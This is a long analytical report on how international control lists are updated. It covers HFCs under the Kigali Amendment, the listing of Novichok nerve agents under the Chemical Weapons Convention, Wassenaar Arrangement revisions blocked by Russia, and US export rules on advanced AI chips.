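CFCs destroy ozone because they carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine but serve many of the same purposes in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. In the early 1990s, HFC-134a became the usual replacement for CFC-12 in household refrigerators and car air conditioning.

The switch to HFCs was legal, and governments encouraged it. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved HFC-134a as a substitute in 1994, and the protocol's fund paid for many factories in developing countries to convert to it. Judged by the treaty's aims, the switch was a success, because the ozone-depleting chemicals were disappearing and industry had replacements for them.

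The switch to HFCs also helped the climate at first. The warming potential of a gas is the heat it traps over a hundred years compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the British government's edition of the treaty text, lists values of 10,900 for CFC-12 and 1,430 for HFC-134a. Replacing the first with the second therefore cut the warming effect of each kilogram by 87 per cent. The danger was that HFC use would grow, because billions of people in hot countries did not yet have air conditioning and were likely to buy it.

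A common substitute for HCFC-22 in air conditioners is a mixture of equal weights of HFC-32 and HFC-125. Its warming potential is about 2,090 on the Kigali figures, compared with 1,810 for HCFC-22, so in this case the substitute was better for the ozone layer but slightly worse for the climate.

The 2007 adjustments are probably the best example of the shortcut working as intended. HCFC production had been rising in developing countries, and IISD reported that the rise was linked to a perverse incentive in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with a warming potential 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide. Under a Kyoto scheme, they could earn valuable credits by destroying this gas, which gave them a reason to make more HCFC-22. The parties responded by moving the main phase-out date for HCFCs from 2030 to 2020 in developed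 countries and from 2040 to 2030 in developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. The new dates were binding within eight months.

But HFCs were the obvious replacement, so the fast procedure increased demand for them. The parties could limit HFCs only through the slow procedure. Without it, they could only encourage countries to choose alternatives that did less harm to the climate.

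### Seven years to Kigali

HFCs were known to warm the climate by 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol listed them among its greenhouse gases. But the protocol set emission targets only for developed countries, which could choose which gases to cut. In June 2005 a co-chair of the Montreal Protocol's refrigeration committee told the parties that HFCs were still the main alternatives to CFCs and HCFCs, and that industry was considering replacements for HFC-134a because of its warming potential. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no further action by the parties on refrigeration after that discussion.

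In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that, without new controls, HFC emissions in 2050 would have 9–19 per cent of the warming effect of that year's carbon dioxide emissions. They expected most of the growth to come from developing countries. Also in 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint proposal.

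India, China and Brazil at first resisted adding HFCs to the protocol, and several Gulf states resisted for longer. They objected that HFCs do not harm the ozone layer and so belonged under the climate treaties, where rich countries had accepted the larger share of the burden. This was a reasonable legal objection, because the protocol's preamble mentions the climatic effects only of substances that deplete ozone. Opponents also worried that the alternatives were expensive, that foreign companies held many of the patents, and that the new equipment might not work well in very hot weather.

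For six years they prevented formal negotiations from starting. The parties agreed on a mandate for a negotiating group only at the end of October 2015 (IISD, 2015), and on a road map towards an amendment a few days later in Dubai. By then China had softened its position and India had submitted its own proposal. The formal talks went quickly, and the parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, less than a year after Dubai. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), an entry in the environmental law database ECOLEX, gives the total length of the negotiations as seven years.

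The text gave the opponents much of what they had asked for. It allows an exemption for very hot countries and offers developing countries two schedules, both later than the one for developed countries. It also states that HFCs remain subject to the climate treaties.

The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, between 26 and 27 months after adoption. Adjustments usually take effect in about nine months, so if the parties could have listed HFCs through one, the listing would have taken effect about a year and a half earlier. That probably overstates the time saved, because the slow procedure did not cause the last year of waiting. The twentieth ratification arrived in November 2017, but the negotiators had set 1 January 2019 as the earliest possible date in the text.

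The time to closure was more than 25 years counting from the first commercial use of HFC-134a, or just under ten counting from the first proposals. In both cases most of the delay came before adoption. Supporters of delegation could reply that a binding vote would have shortened that stage too. Under the amendment procedure, two thirds of the parties could have outvoted India and China in 2010, but the two countries would then have declined to ratify. A binding vote would have removed that option, but the protocol's record of consensus gives no evidence of how outvoted governments would have reacted.

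### The phase-down in 2026

The Kigali Amendment lists eighteen HFCs and reduces their use without ending it. Each country has a baseline, which for most developed countries is

$$B = \bar{H}_{2011\text{–}2013} + 0.15\,C,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is its average yearly consumption of HFCs in those three years and $C$ is its baseline for HCFCs, both in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If a country averaged 100 million tonnes of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 40 million, its baseline would be 106 million, and its limit in 2026, at 60 per cent, would be 63.6 million. Because the limit applies to the total warming effect, the country can decide for itself which HFCs to give up first.

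Parties that have ratified fall into four groups:

| Group | Limit in 2026 | Next change | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 60% of baseline | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 65% | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 100% (a freeze since 2024) | 90% from 2029 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | None yet | Freeze from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

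The last group's baselines depend on what its members consume in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a country can raise its later limit by using more HFCs in those years. The first group could not do this, because its baseline years were already over when the parties met in Kigali.

More than 160 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by the end of 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* dates Pakistan's ratification to 22 October 2025 and Malta's to 19 December 2025, more than nine years after adoption. Malta's delay had little practical effect because EU law already restricted HFCs there. Pakistan's delay mattered more in principle, but its first HFC limit was still two years away.

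Ratifying parties have one means of putting pressure on other countries, the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with those that stay outside it, which starts only in 2033. A country that wants to keep importing HFCs from ratifying parties therefore has several years left to decide whether to ratify.

Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can use adjustments to tighten these schedules and revise the warming potentials. If the next substitute turns out to be harmful, controlling it will require a new amendment. Many manufacturers have already moved to hydrofluoroolefins, which no annex lists. These chemicals warm the climate very little but can break down into a persistent acid.

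### The illegal production of CFC-11

A wider or faster listing power would have made no difference to the protocol's best-known violation, because the chemical involved, CFC-11, had been on the list since 1987. Manufacturers once used it widely in insulating foam. From 2010 the production ban covered developing countries too, apart from small exempted uses, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen steadily.

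In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. They thought leaks from old equipment were unlikely to explain the rise, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11. In 2019 a second team, using measurements from South Korea and Japan, traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

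HFCs and the new CFC-11 production both undermined the parties' aims, but only HFCs were missing from the control list. Companies that made HFCs were following the rules, so the remedy was to change the rules. The CFC-11 producers were breaking a rule that had been clear for decades, and the problem was detection and enforcement. The rise in CFC-11 emissions was first reported about six years after it began, and emissions then fell within roughly a year without any change to the treaty.

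## The Chemical Weapons Convention: adding the Novichok agents

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast procedure for adding new chemicals to its lists. The procedure has existed since the convention entered into force in 1997, but the parties first used it successfully after an assassination attempt in the English city of Salisbury. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The convention's lists included no Novichoks. Britain and many other governments accused Russian military intelligence of the attack, and Russia denied involvement. Any change to the lists would have to follow a procedure that gave Russia the same rights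 as every other party.

### What the convention already prohibited

Under Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire or keep chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons by their purpose, a test known as the general purpose criterion, which covers both toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them). Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons, and a holder may keep only types and amounts that fit the purpose. Chlorine is therefore an illegal weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a town, even though it is on none of the convention's lists and water companies use it every day.

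The same rule covered the agent used in Salisbury, as Sanders-Zakre pointed out in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (2019). The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the convention's inspections. The convention's three lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex that contains them, in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no peaceful use.

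Before the listing, a government could make a small amount of Novichok to test gas masks or antidotes without telling OPCW. The convention requires declarations from plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but the lowest threshold is 30 tonnes a year, and a few milligrams of a nerve agent can kill. The gap was therefore in verification. Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi, credits Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist from the Soviet programme, with first making the structures public. He published them in a 2008 memoir, but in 2013 OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered that it had too little information to comment on the agents. The gap closed 27 months after the Salisbury attack and more than eleven years after the memoir. Listing a chemical also puts its structure in an official document, which may have made governments reluctant to act earlier.

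Courts and governments have had to decide where this prohibition stops. In 2014 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and door handle of her husband's lover. On a literal reading, she had broken the American law that implements the convention, but the court held that the law did not cover a minor local assault. The convention's permission for law enforcement use raised a more serious question, because a government might claim that it allowed the police to spray people with powerful sedatives. In December 2021, without amending the treaty, the parties voted over Russia's opposition to treat the aerosolised use of drugs that act on the central nervous system as inconsistent with that permission.

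### Changing the schedules without ratification

Under Article XV, an ordinary amendment to the convention must be adopted at a special conference, where a majority of all parties must vote for it and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Russia could have blocked such an amendment by voting against it.

A simpler procedure applies to technical and administrative changes to most of the annexes, and all changes to the schedules must follow it:

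1. A party submits a proposal to OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it to the other parties.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences and report to the parties.
3. The Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
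5. If anyone objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which all parties take part, decides at its next session. It tries for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, which binds all of them 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

The silence rule resembles the tacit acceptance used in shipping law, except that a state cannot exempt itself by objecting. An objection only sends the question to the Conference, and if the state loses there, the change still binds it. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that no party has to ratify such a change.

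The parties can use this procedure to amend the schedules, for example by adding a nerve agent, but not to amend the definition of a chemical weapon in the main text, which includes the general purpose criterion.

### Two rival proposals

The OPCW confirmed the identity of the Salisbury agent by 12 April 2018, less than six weeks after the attack. Six months later, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia replied in November with its own five-part list. The dates below come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The number of days since each proposal is in brackets.

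| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 (59) | 29 January 2019 (61) |
| Council's decision | 14 January 2019 (90): adopt | 25 February 2019 (88): reject |
| Objection within 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Conference's decision | 27 November 2019 (407) | 27 November 2019 (363), in modified form |
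| Legal effect | 7 June 2020 (600) | 7 June 2020 (556) |

The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus. The Moscow Times quoted Canada's ambassador to the OPCW, Sabine Nolke, as writing that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break". A party then objected within the 90 days allowed. The OPCW did not name the party, but Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia initially objected to the proposal.

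Without an objection, the change could have taken effect about 360 days after the proposal: 90 for the Council, 90 for the parties and 180 after notification. It took 600 days, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. Most of the delay was spent waiting for the Conference, which normally meets in November. The parties might have shortened the wait by holding a special session, as they had in June 2018. They could also have set a period shorter than 180 days between notification and entry into force. Instead they used the time to negotiate with Russia and kept the normal period.

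OPCW's staff concluded that four of the five parts of Russia's own proposal met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not. According to a Canadian diplomat whom Sanders-Zakre cites, Russia refused to remove the fifth part, and the Council rejected the whole proposal. The Russian embassy in the Netherlands blamed "politicized causes". A party again objected, which kept the proposal under consideration, and the four governments held talks over the summer. Russia submitted a modified version on 24 September 2019, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus two months later.

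The fifth part of Russia's proposal had been dropped. The third, a single Novichok compound outside the two families, became entry 15 of Schedule 1. The fourth became entry 16, which covers carbamates, a chemically different type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War. Costanzi Research says that Russia replaced the first two parts with the wording of the joint proposal, but the text that the Conference adopted still has them in a narrower form. This made no practical difference, because the families in the joint proposal already included the same compounds. The OPCW lists some of these compounds as examples under entries 13 and 14, which cover the two families.

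Russia delayed the change but did not weaken it. The joint proposal passed unaltered, and the bargaining added two entries that OPCW's staff considered justified. This is a better result than one would expect from Guzman's account of hold-outs, perhaps because Russia had no veto to trade for concessions. Russia had also recently lost a vote, in June 2018, when OPCW's members gave the organisation power to investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks. CBW Events, which documents the convention's meetings, notes that a vote was the only way to adopt that measure. Russian diplomats could reasonably expect to lose again. But because the Conference reached consensus on the schedules, the case does not show how a government would behave after being outvoted on a listing.

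### What the listing changed

A party may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. It must make them in declared facilities, which OPCW inspects, except for some small-scale laboratory work. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained how these rules would apply to the new entries. From 7 June 2020, parties had to notify OPCW of any transfer to another party. By 2 October they had to declare the work they planned for 2021, and by 31 March 2021 the work they had done since the listing took effect. Inspectors would visit newly declared facilities as soon as possible.

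The convention set no deadline for declaring a facility that was already working with a chemical when the parties listed it. OPCW staff issued guidance applying the October deadline to these facilities, so an existing laboratory could remain undeclared for nearly four months after the change became binding.

These duties make cheating harder to excuse. If inspectors find an undeclared stock of an unlisted chemical, its owner can claim a permitted purpose, and the inspectors must judge whether the amount and circumstances fit that claim. Once the chemical is in Schedule 1, failing to declare a facility that must be declared is itself a violation. Routine inspections therefore depend on the list, although the prohibition also covers unlisted chemicals.

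### Three countries and three dates

A change that binds every government on the same day can still enter national law at different times. India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) issued a notification on 12 May that added the chemicals to its national list from 7 June, the day the treaty change took effect. The United States, which had co-sponsored the joint proposal, updated its regulations seven months later, on 7 January 2021, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Amendments to the CWCR*.

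Official sources in Canada, another sponsor, give different dates for the changes. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), the official publication of the text, says they entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, but does not explain why. Under Article XV, they had bound Canada since 7 June 2020, which is the date given for the new list on the foreign ministry's web page, Global Affairs Canada's *Chemical weapons*.

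The later date probably records a domestic formality. Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty Actions Taken by Canada in 2022* (2023) describes a similar case under the Rotterdam Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous chemicals. Changes to an annex bound Canada automatically in September 2019, but the government did not issue an order giving domestic authority to accept them until April 2022. The ministry said the government issued the order partly to follow Canadian treaty practice. A similar order for the Novichok listing would explain the February date, although the ministry does not date such changes consistently. For the Rotterdam changes, it gave the automatic date as the date of entry into force for Canada, but for changes to an anti-doping treaty it gave a date fifteen months after they took effect internationally.

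Canada's implementing act contained a copy of the convention's original schedules. In March 2020 the government introduced a bill to delete that copy, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020). But Justice Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995), in an edition current to September 2021, shows no amendment after June 2019. The latest edition dates the most recent amendment to 20 June 2024, and that amendment probably came from a later version of the same bill. If so, Canada took more than four years to remove an outdated copy of the list, over twice as long as the international procedure for changing the list itself. Other countries can avoid this problem if their statutes refer to the current schedules instead of reproducing them.

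### Listing by family

Three of the four new entries describe families of chemicals. Each gives a fixed core and the groups that may be attached to it, and every combination counts as listed unless the schedule exempts it. This prevents a chemist from escaping the list by making a small change to a molecule.

Entry 14, for example, allows carbon chains of up to ten atoms at four positions. Two of the positions are interchangeable, so counting only straight chains of one to ten atoms gives

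$$10 \times 10 \times \frac{10 \times 11}{2} = 5{,}500$$

compounds. Branched chains and rings add many more. The corresponding part of Russia's proposal allowed only chains of one or two atoms at three positions and fixed the remaining one, which gives six compounds. The joint proposal was therefore much better protection against substitutes, even though both versions described the same basic type of agent.

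The drawback is that a company or customs officer can no longer check every compound by looking for its name. Most members of these families have probably never been made. The OPCW publishes a handbook to help, and NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024), the edition that India's national authority for the convention has put online, includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals. Someone with a compound that is not in the handbook still has to compare its structure with the schedule entries.

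Families can also be too narrow. Costanzi Research recommends extending entry 15, which covers only one compound, to that compound's whole family, and adding another group of Novichoks that Mirzayanov described but the parties left out. In *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), Costanzi and the arms control scholar Gregory Koblentz also called for a review of the main precursors, covering both the schedules and governments' export-control lists. Schedule 1 contains four precursors of older nerve agents, but the 2019 changes added none for the Novichoks. A producer could therefore acquire some of the ingredients without triggering the duties that apply to the finished agent.

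The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect. That October, the OPCW reported that the nerve agent in his samples resembled the chemicals in entries 14 and 15 but was not on the schedules. The general purpose criterion still prohibited its use. The Government of Canada (2021) called the poisoning an attempted assassination with a Novichok-type weapon and complained that Russia had not investigated it more than a year later. A wider family entry might have covered this agent, but a government planning a murder would be very unlikely to have declared it.

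## The Wassenaar Arrangement: annual revision by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so one member's objection is enough to keep an item off its common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, Russia could delay the Novichok listing but not prevent it, because the other parties could have outvoted it.

### A yearly cycle without a treaty

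The arrangement replaced COCOM, a group of 17 mostly Western states that restricted exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Russia was a founding member of the new body, so it has had a veto from the start. The arrangement began with 33 states in 1996 and now has 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. They include the United States, India and 26 of the EU's 27 members, but not China.

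Governments have to copy each listing into national law, but they can control items that are not on the common lists, as SIPRI points out. Any country can therefore still impose a control on its own when a veto blocks a shared one.

Governments usually submit proposals early in the year. National specialists in the Experts Group then work through the technical wording and prepare recommendations for the December plenary. A proposal that even one delegation still opposes at that point has to wait for the next cycle. Outside events can also delay revisions. In 2020 the arrangement cancelled every meeting because of the pandemic, and according to NTI the 2019 lists stayed in force. The members agreed on updates again in December 2021, although they did not hold another plenary until late 2022.

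The EU adds each round of changes to its own law through a delegated act, and the dates for the last three rounds are very regular. These dates come from the plenary chairs' statements, Commission documents and, for 2026, Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

| Plenary ended | Commission adopted the EU list | EU list took effect | Days from plenary |
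|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 8 November 2024 | 344 |
| 5 December 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 15 November 2025 | 345 |
| 4 December 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 351 |

The EU therefore updates its list with one plenary's changes just before the next plenary meets. A proposal submitted in March will become EU law about twenty months later, even if nobody objects. The Commission adopts its act roughly nine months after each plenary, and Parliament and the Council then normally have two months to object, so faster drafting would save much more time than shorter scrutiny.

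### Intrusion software, 2013–2022

The arrangement's attempt to control spying software shows what can go wrong when members adopt a poorly worded entry. In March 2011, Egyptian protesters who entered a state security building found documents offering the government FinFisher, a program for secretly monitoring computers. Similar reports followed from other countries, and in December 2013 the plenary agreed to control such surveillance tools.

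The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because people with infected laptops would then have needed a licence to travel.

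Security researchers also write code that defeats a device's protections, because this is often the only way to prove a flaw exists. They then send the details to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. Under the 2013 wording, those details could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The arrangement's members negotiate in private, and many researchers saw the wording only after the plenary had adopted it.

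The EU added the entry to its list at the end of 2014. BIS published a draft US rule on 20 May 2015 and invited comments. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS said it would normally refuse licences for products that exploited undisclosed flaws. Researchers and technology companies objected strongly. Google said it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, and multinational companies worried that their staff in different countries could not discuss a flaw with each other.

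BIS did not finalise the draft, and in March 2016 the US government accepted that the Wassenaar text itself needed to change. The plenary that December did not resolve the problem. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the wording on related products. In October 2021 BIS issued an interim final rule, which included a licence exception for most legitimate security work and took effect on 7 March 2022.

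Closing the gap took just under four years in the EU and eleven years in the United States, counting from the Egyptian documents. The need for consensus caused only part of the American delay. The members took 21 months to correct the text after Washington asked for changes, but BIS then took almost four years to issue a rule based on it. Some of the objections were also more about the American draft than the Wassenaar entry. EU exporters could already send most listed goods to the United States, Japan and several other allies under a standing authorisation, without applying for individual licences.

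A public consultation before December 2013 would probably have revealed the problem, with a delay of a few months. Once the members had adopted the entry, correcting it required all of them to agree again.

### What Russia has blocked

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a more serious problem, Russia's refusal of some proposed controls. The arrangement doesn't publish its negotiations, so there is no public record of each proposal and who opposed it. The best available guide to what Russia refused is the controls that other governments then adopted on their own. According to SIPRI, members had proposed and discussed the items they control at Wassenaar. These items include quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and chips with very high computing performance.

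WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports the view of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Russia values membership as a source of international status and as a way to stop proposals that could harm its interests. EU sanctions law gives Russia a further reason to object to new entries. It bans the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, which normally follows the Wassenaar list, so a new entry would usually extend the ban.

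In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one". But Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. The remaining members could found a new body, though they would then have to decide what to do with the old one.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have added some controls since 2022, so Helder (2025) overstates when writing, in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since then. The members added technologies for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion in 2022. In 2024, as the Arrangement announced, they added sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for producing certain metal powders used in 3D printing. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates, clarifications and removals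 but announces no new controls.

The members can still agree to relax controls. Recent changes agreed through the export control regimes raised the general power limit for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts and the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The 2025 plenary removed underwater cameras and lights from the list because the members no longer considered them militarily significant. These changes spare companies from seeking licences for ordinary goods, but they do not address new technologies that Russia does not want to control.

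The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year.

### Matching controls outside the arrangement

In 2024, several governments introduced controls without waiting for consensus at Wassenaar. Britain controlled quantum computers and some chip technologies in April, and Canada followed in the summer. In September, the United States issued an interim final rule covering quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items. The rule included a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to adopt similar controls. The International Institute for Strategic Studies describes the resulting systems as largely harmonised but legally separate, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026).

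The governments evidently coordinated their wording. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several countries had adopted identical limits for quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) for machines with very low error rates. Officials declined to explain the scientific basis for the numbers. Moving outside the arrangement avoided the veto but did not make the process more open.

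Other countries took longer. Switzerland announced controls in spring 2025 but had not yet published the list of items, according to The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies* (2025). New Zealand added national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing on 30 October 2025, according to the University of Liège (2025). The EU had common controls two weeks later, more than nineteen months after Britain. Until then, an exporter's obligations depended on its member state, because some members had acted earlier under national law.

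The Commission had proposed common controls in a white paper of 24 January 2024, and the 2025 update put them into EU law. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the updated list as the first EU list to include items that the export control regimes had not agreed on. The Commission gave most of these items numbers in a separate "500 series".

The new list came almost 22 months after the white paper. If the Wassenaar plenary of November 2023 had accepted the same items, the EU's usual schedule would have put them into law in November 2024. Working around the veto therefore took about a year longer than consensus would have, but it was much better than waiting for Russia to lift it.

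### Was the EU allowed to do this?

Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the European Commission amend the dual-use list only in line with commitments that member states have "accepted as members of" the export control regimes, or by ratifying treaties. Russia's veto had prevented any Wassenaar decision on the new items, so the Commission relied on the member states' notice of 23 May 2025, which described their further commitments as accepted "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". In the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission says that its power includes commitments not yet on the arrangement's own list.

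This is a possible reading of Article 17, because the article refers to what member states have accepted, not to what the arrangement has adopted. But a commitment accepted "as members" of a body more naturally means one made within that body. If a promise among EU governments is enough, the requirement for an international commitment hardly limits the Commission, since the governments can create one whenever they agree. A smaller, factual difficulty is that Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it could not have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" may have been meant to deal with this.

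The best defence is that the Commission did not act alone. All 27 governments had accepted the commitments, and neither Parliament nor the Council used its power to stop the act during the scrutiny period. By the Commission's account, however, this route depended on unanimity among 27 states instead of 42, so a single reluctant EU government might have been able to block it.

Other criticism concerns quantum export controls in general. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* describes scholars who doubt that broad national security claims have a solid basis in international law outside wartime. Some fear that the controls will divide international research networks. Others want European countries to build coalitions and invest in their own capacity before adopting bloc-wide rules. Holland High Tech (2025) reports a more favourable view from the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis,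 who called the 2025 update vital for European companies' economic security. The report adds that common rules may protect individual governments from the kind of pressure that led the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

### Faster changes, uneven coverage

The EU has used the new route a second time. Member states notified the Commission of more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the controls took effect on 20 November, just over seven months later.

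One of the changes dealt with a gap that a threshold had left. The 2025 list covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The 2026 list adds chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is essentially

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}.$$

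A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and now needs a licence. If the same performance is spread over 400 square millimetres, the density is 5 and the new entry does not apply. The density test makes it harder to avoid the control by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. US rules began using the same two numbers in November 2023, three years before the EU adopted them.

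In the 2026 update, the EU also removed the know-how for developing, producing or using quantum computers from the general entry for computer technology. Quantum computers themselves and technology for some of their main components remain controlled. The EU made this correction in a single annual update, without asking 42 governments to agree. If the 2025 entries contain other mistakes, the EU can probably correct them faster than the Wassenaar members corrected the definition of intrusion software.

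This faster route leaves coverage less complete. Many countries outside the arrangement model their own lists on its lists, and Molnár says it holds regular discussions with 45 of them. The blocked items are missing from the Wassenaar list, so a government that copies it will have to choose between several national versions to control them. Some countries will follow a larger neighbour, as Norway does by matching the EU list. Others may leave the items uncontrolled, which matters most if those countries can supply the items or resell imported ones.

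A Wassenaar listing would not have covered everyone either. China is outside the arrangement and has its own quantum and chip industries, and Russia could have agreed to an entry and then not enforced it. Acting without consensus therefore loses less in practice than the difference between 42 states and a coalition of allies suggests. The loss depends mainly on how many countries outside the coalition can supply the technology.

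## US interim final rules on advanced chips

The United States restricted exports of AI chips without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to list them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls on 7 October 2022, and the limits on chips took effect two weeks later. No other government could veto the rule, and companies could comment only after BIS had issued it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS promised to switch to international controls if one of the export control regimes adopted them.

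BIS can do more on its own than most regulators because US export law covers many foreign-made goods. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using American software and equipment. Under a foreign direct product rule, the use of that software and equipment is enough to bring the finished chips under US control.

Three gaps have opened in these controls since 2022:

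| Gap | First known use | Binding response | Time to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800 chip, with slower links than the 2022 limit | 7 November 2022 | Rule in force 17 November 2023 | 375 days |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, just under the 2023 limits | 9 November 2023 | Letter to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | 517 days |
| Chinese companies renting chips in other countries | By 17 October 2023 | Rule due in force 19 November 2026 | 1,129 days |

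The two chip dates come from the first press and analyst reports. The rental date is the date of a BIS rule that mentions the practice, so the practice must have begun earlier.

### The A800 and the limit on links

Training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. In 2022, BIS therefore controlled only chips that could both transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power that it later called total processing performance (TPP).

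Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its main AI chip at the time, gives a speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore

$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992,$$

which is 4 per cent above the limit. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached the other limit with nothing to spare. For the A800, Nvidia kept the same processor and cut the links to 400, a third below the limit. The A800 needed no licence.

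| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.91 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The densities assume chip areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H20.

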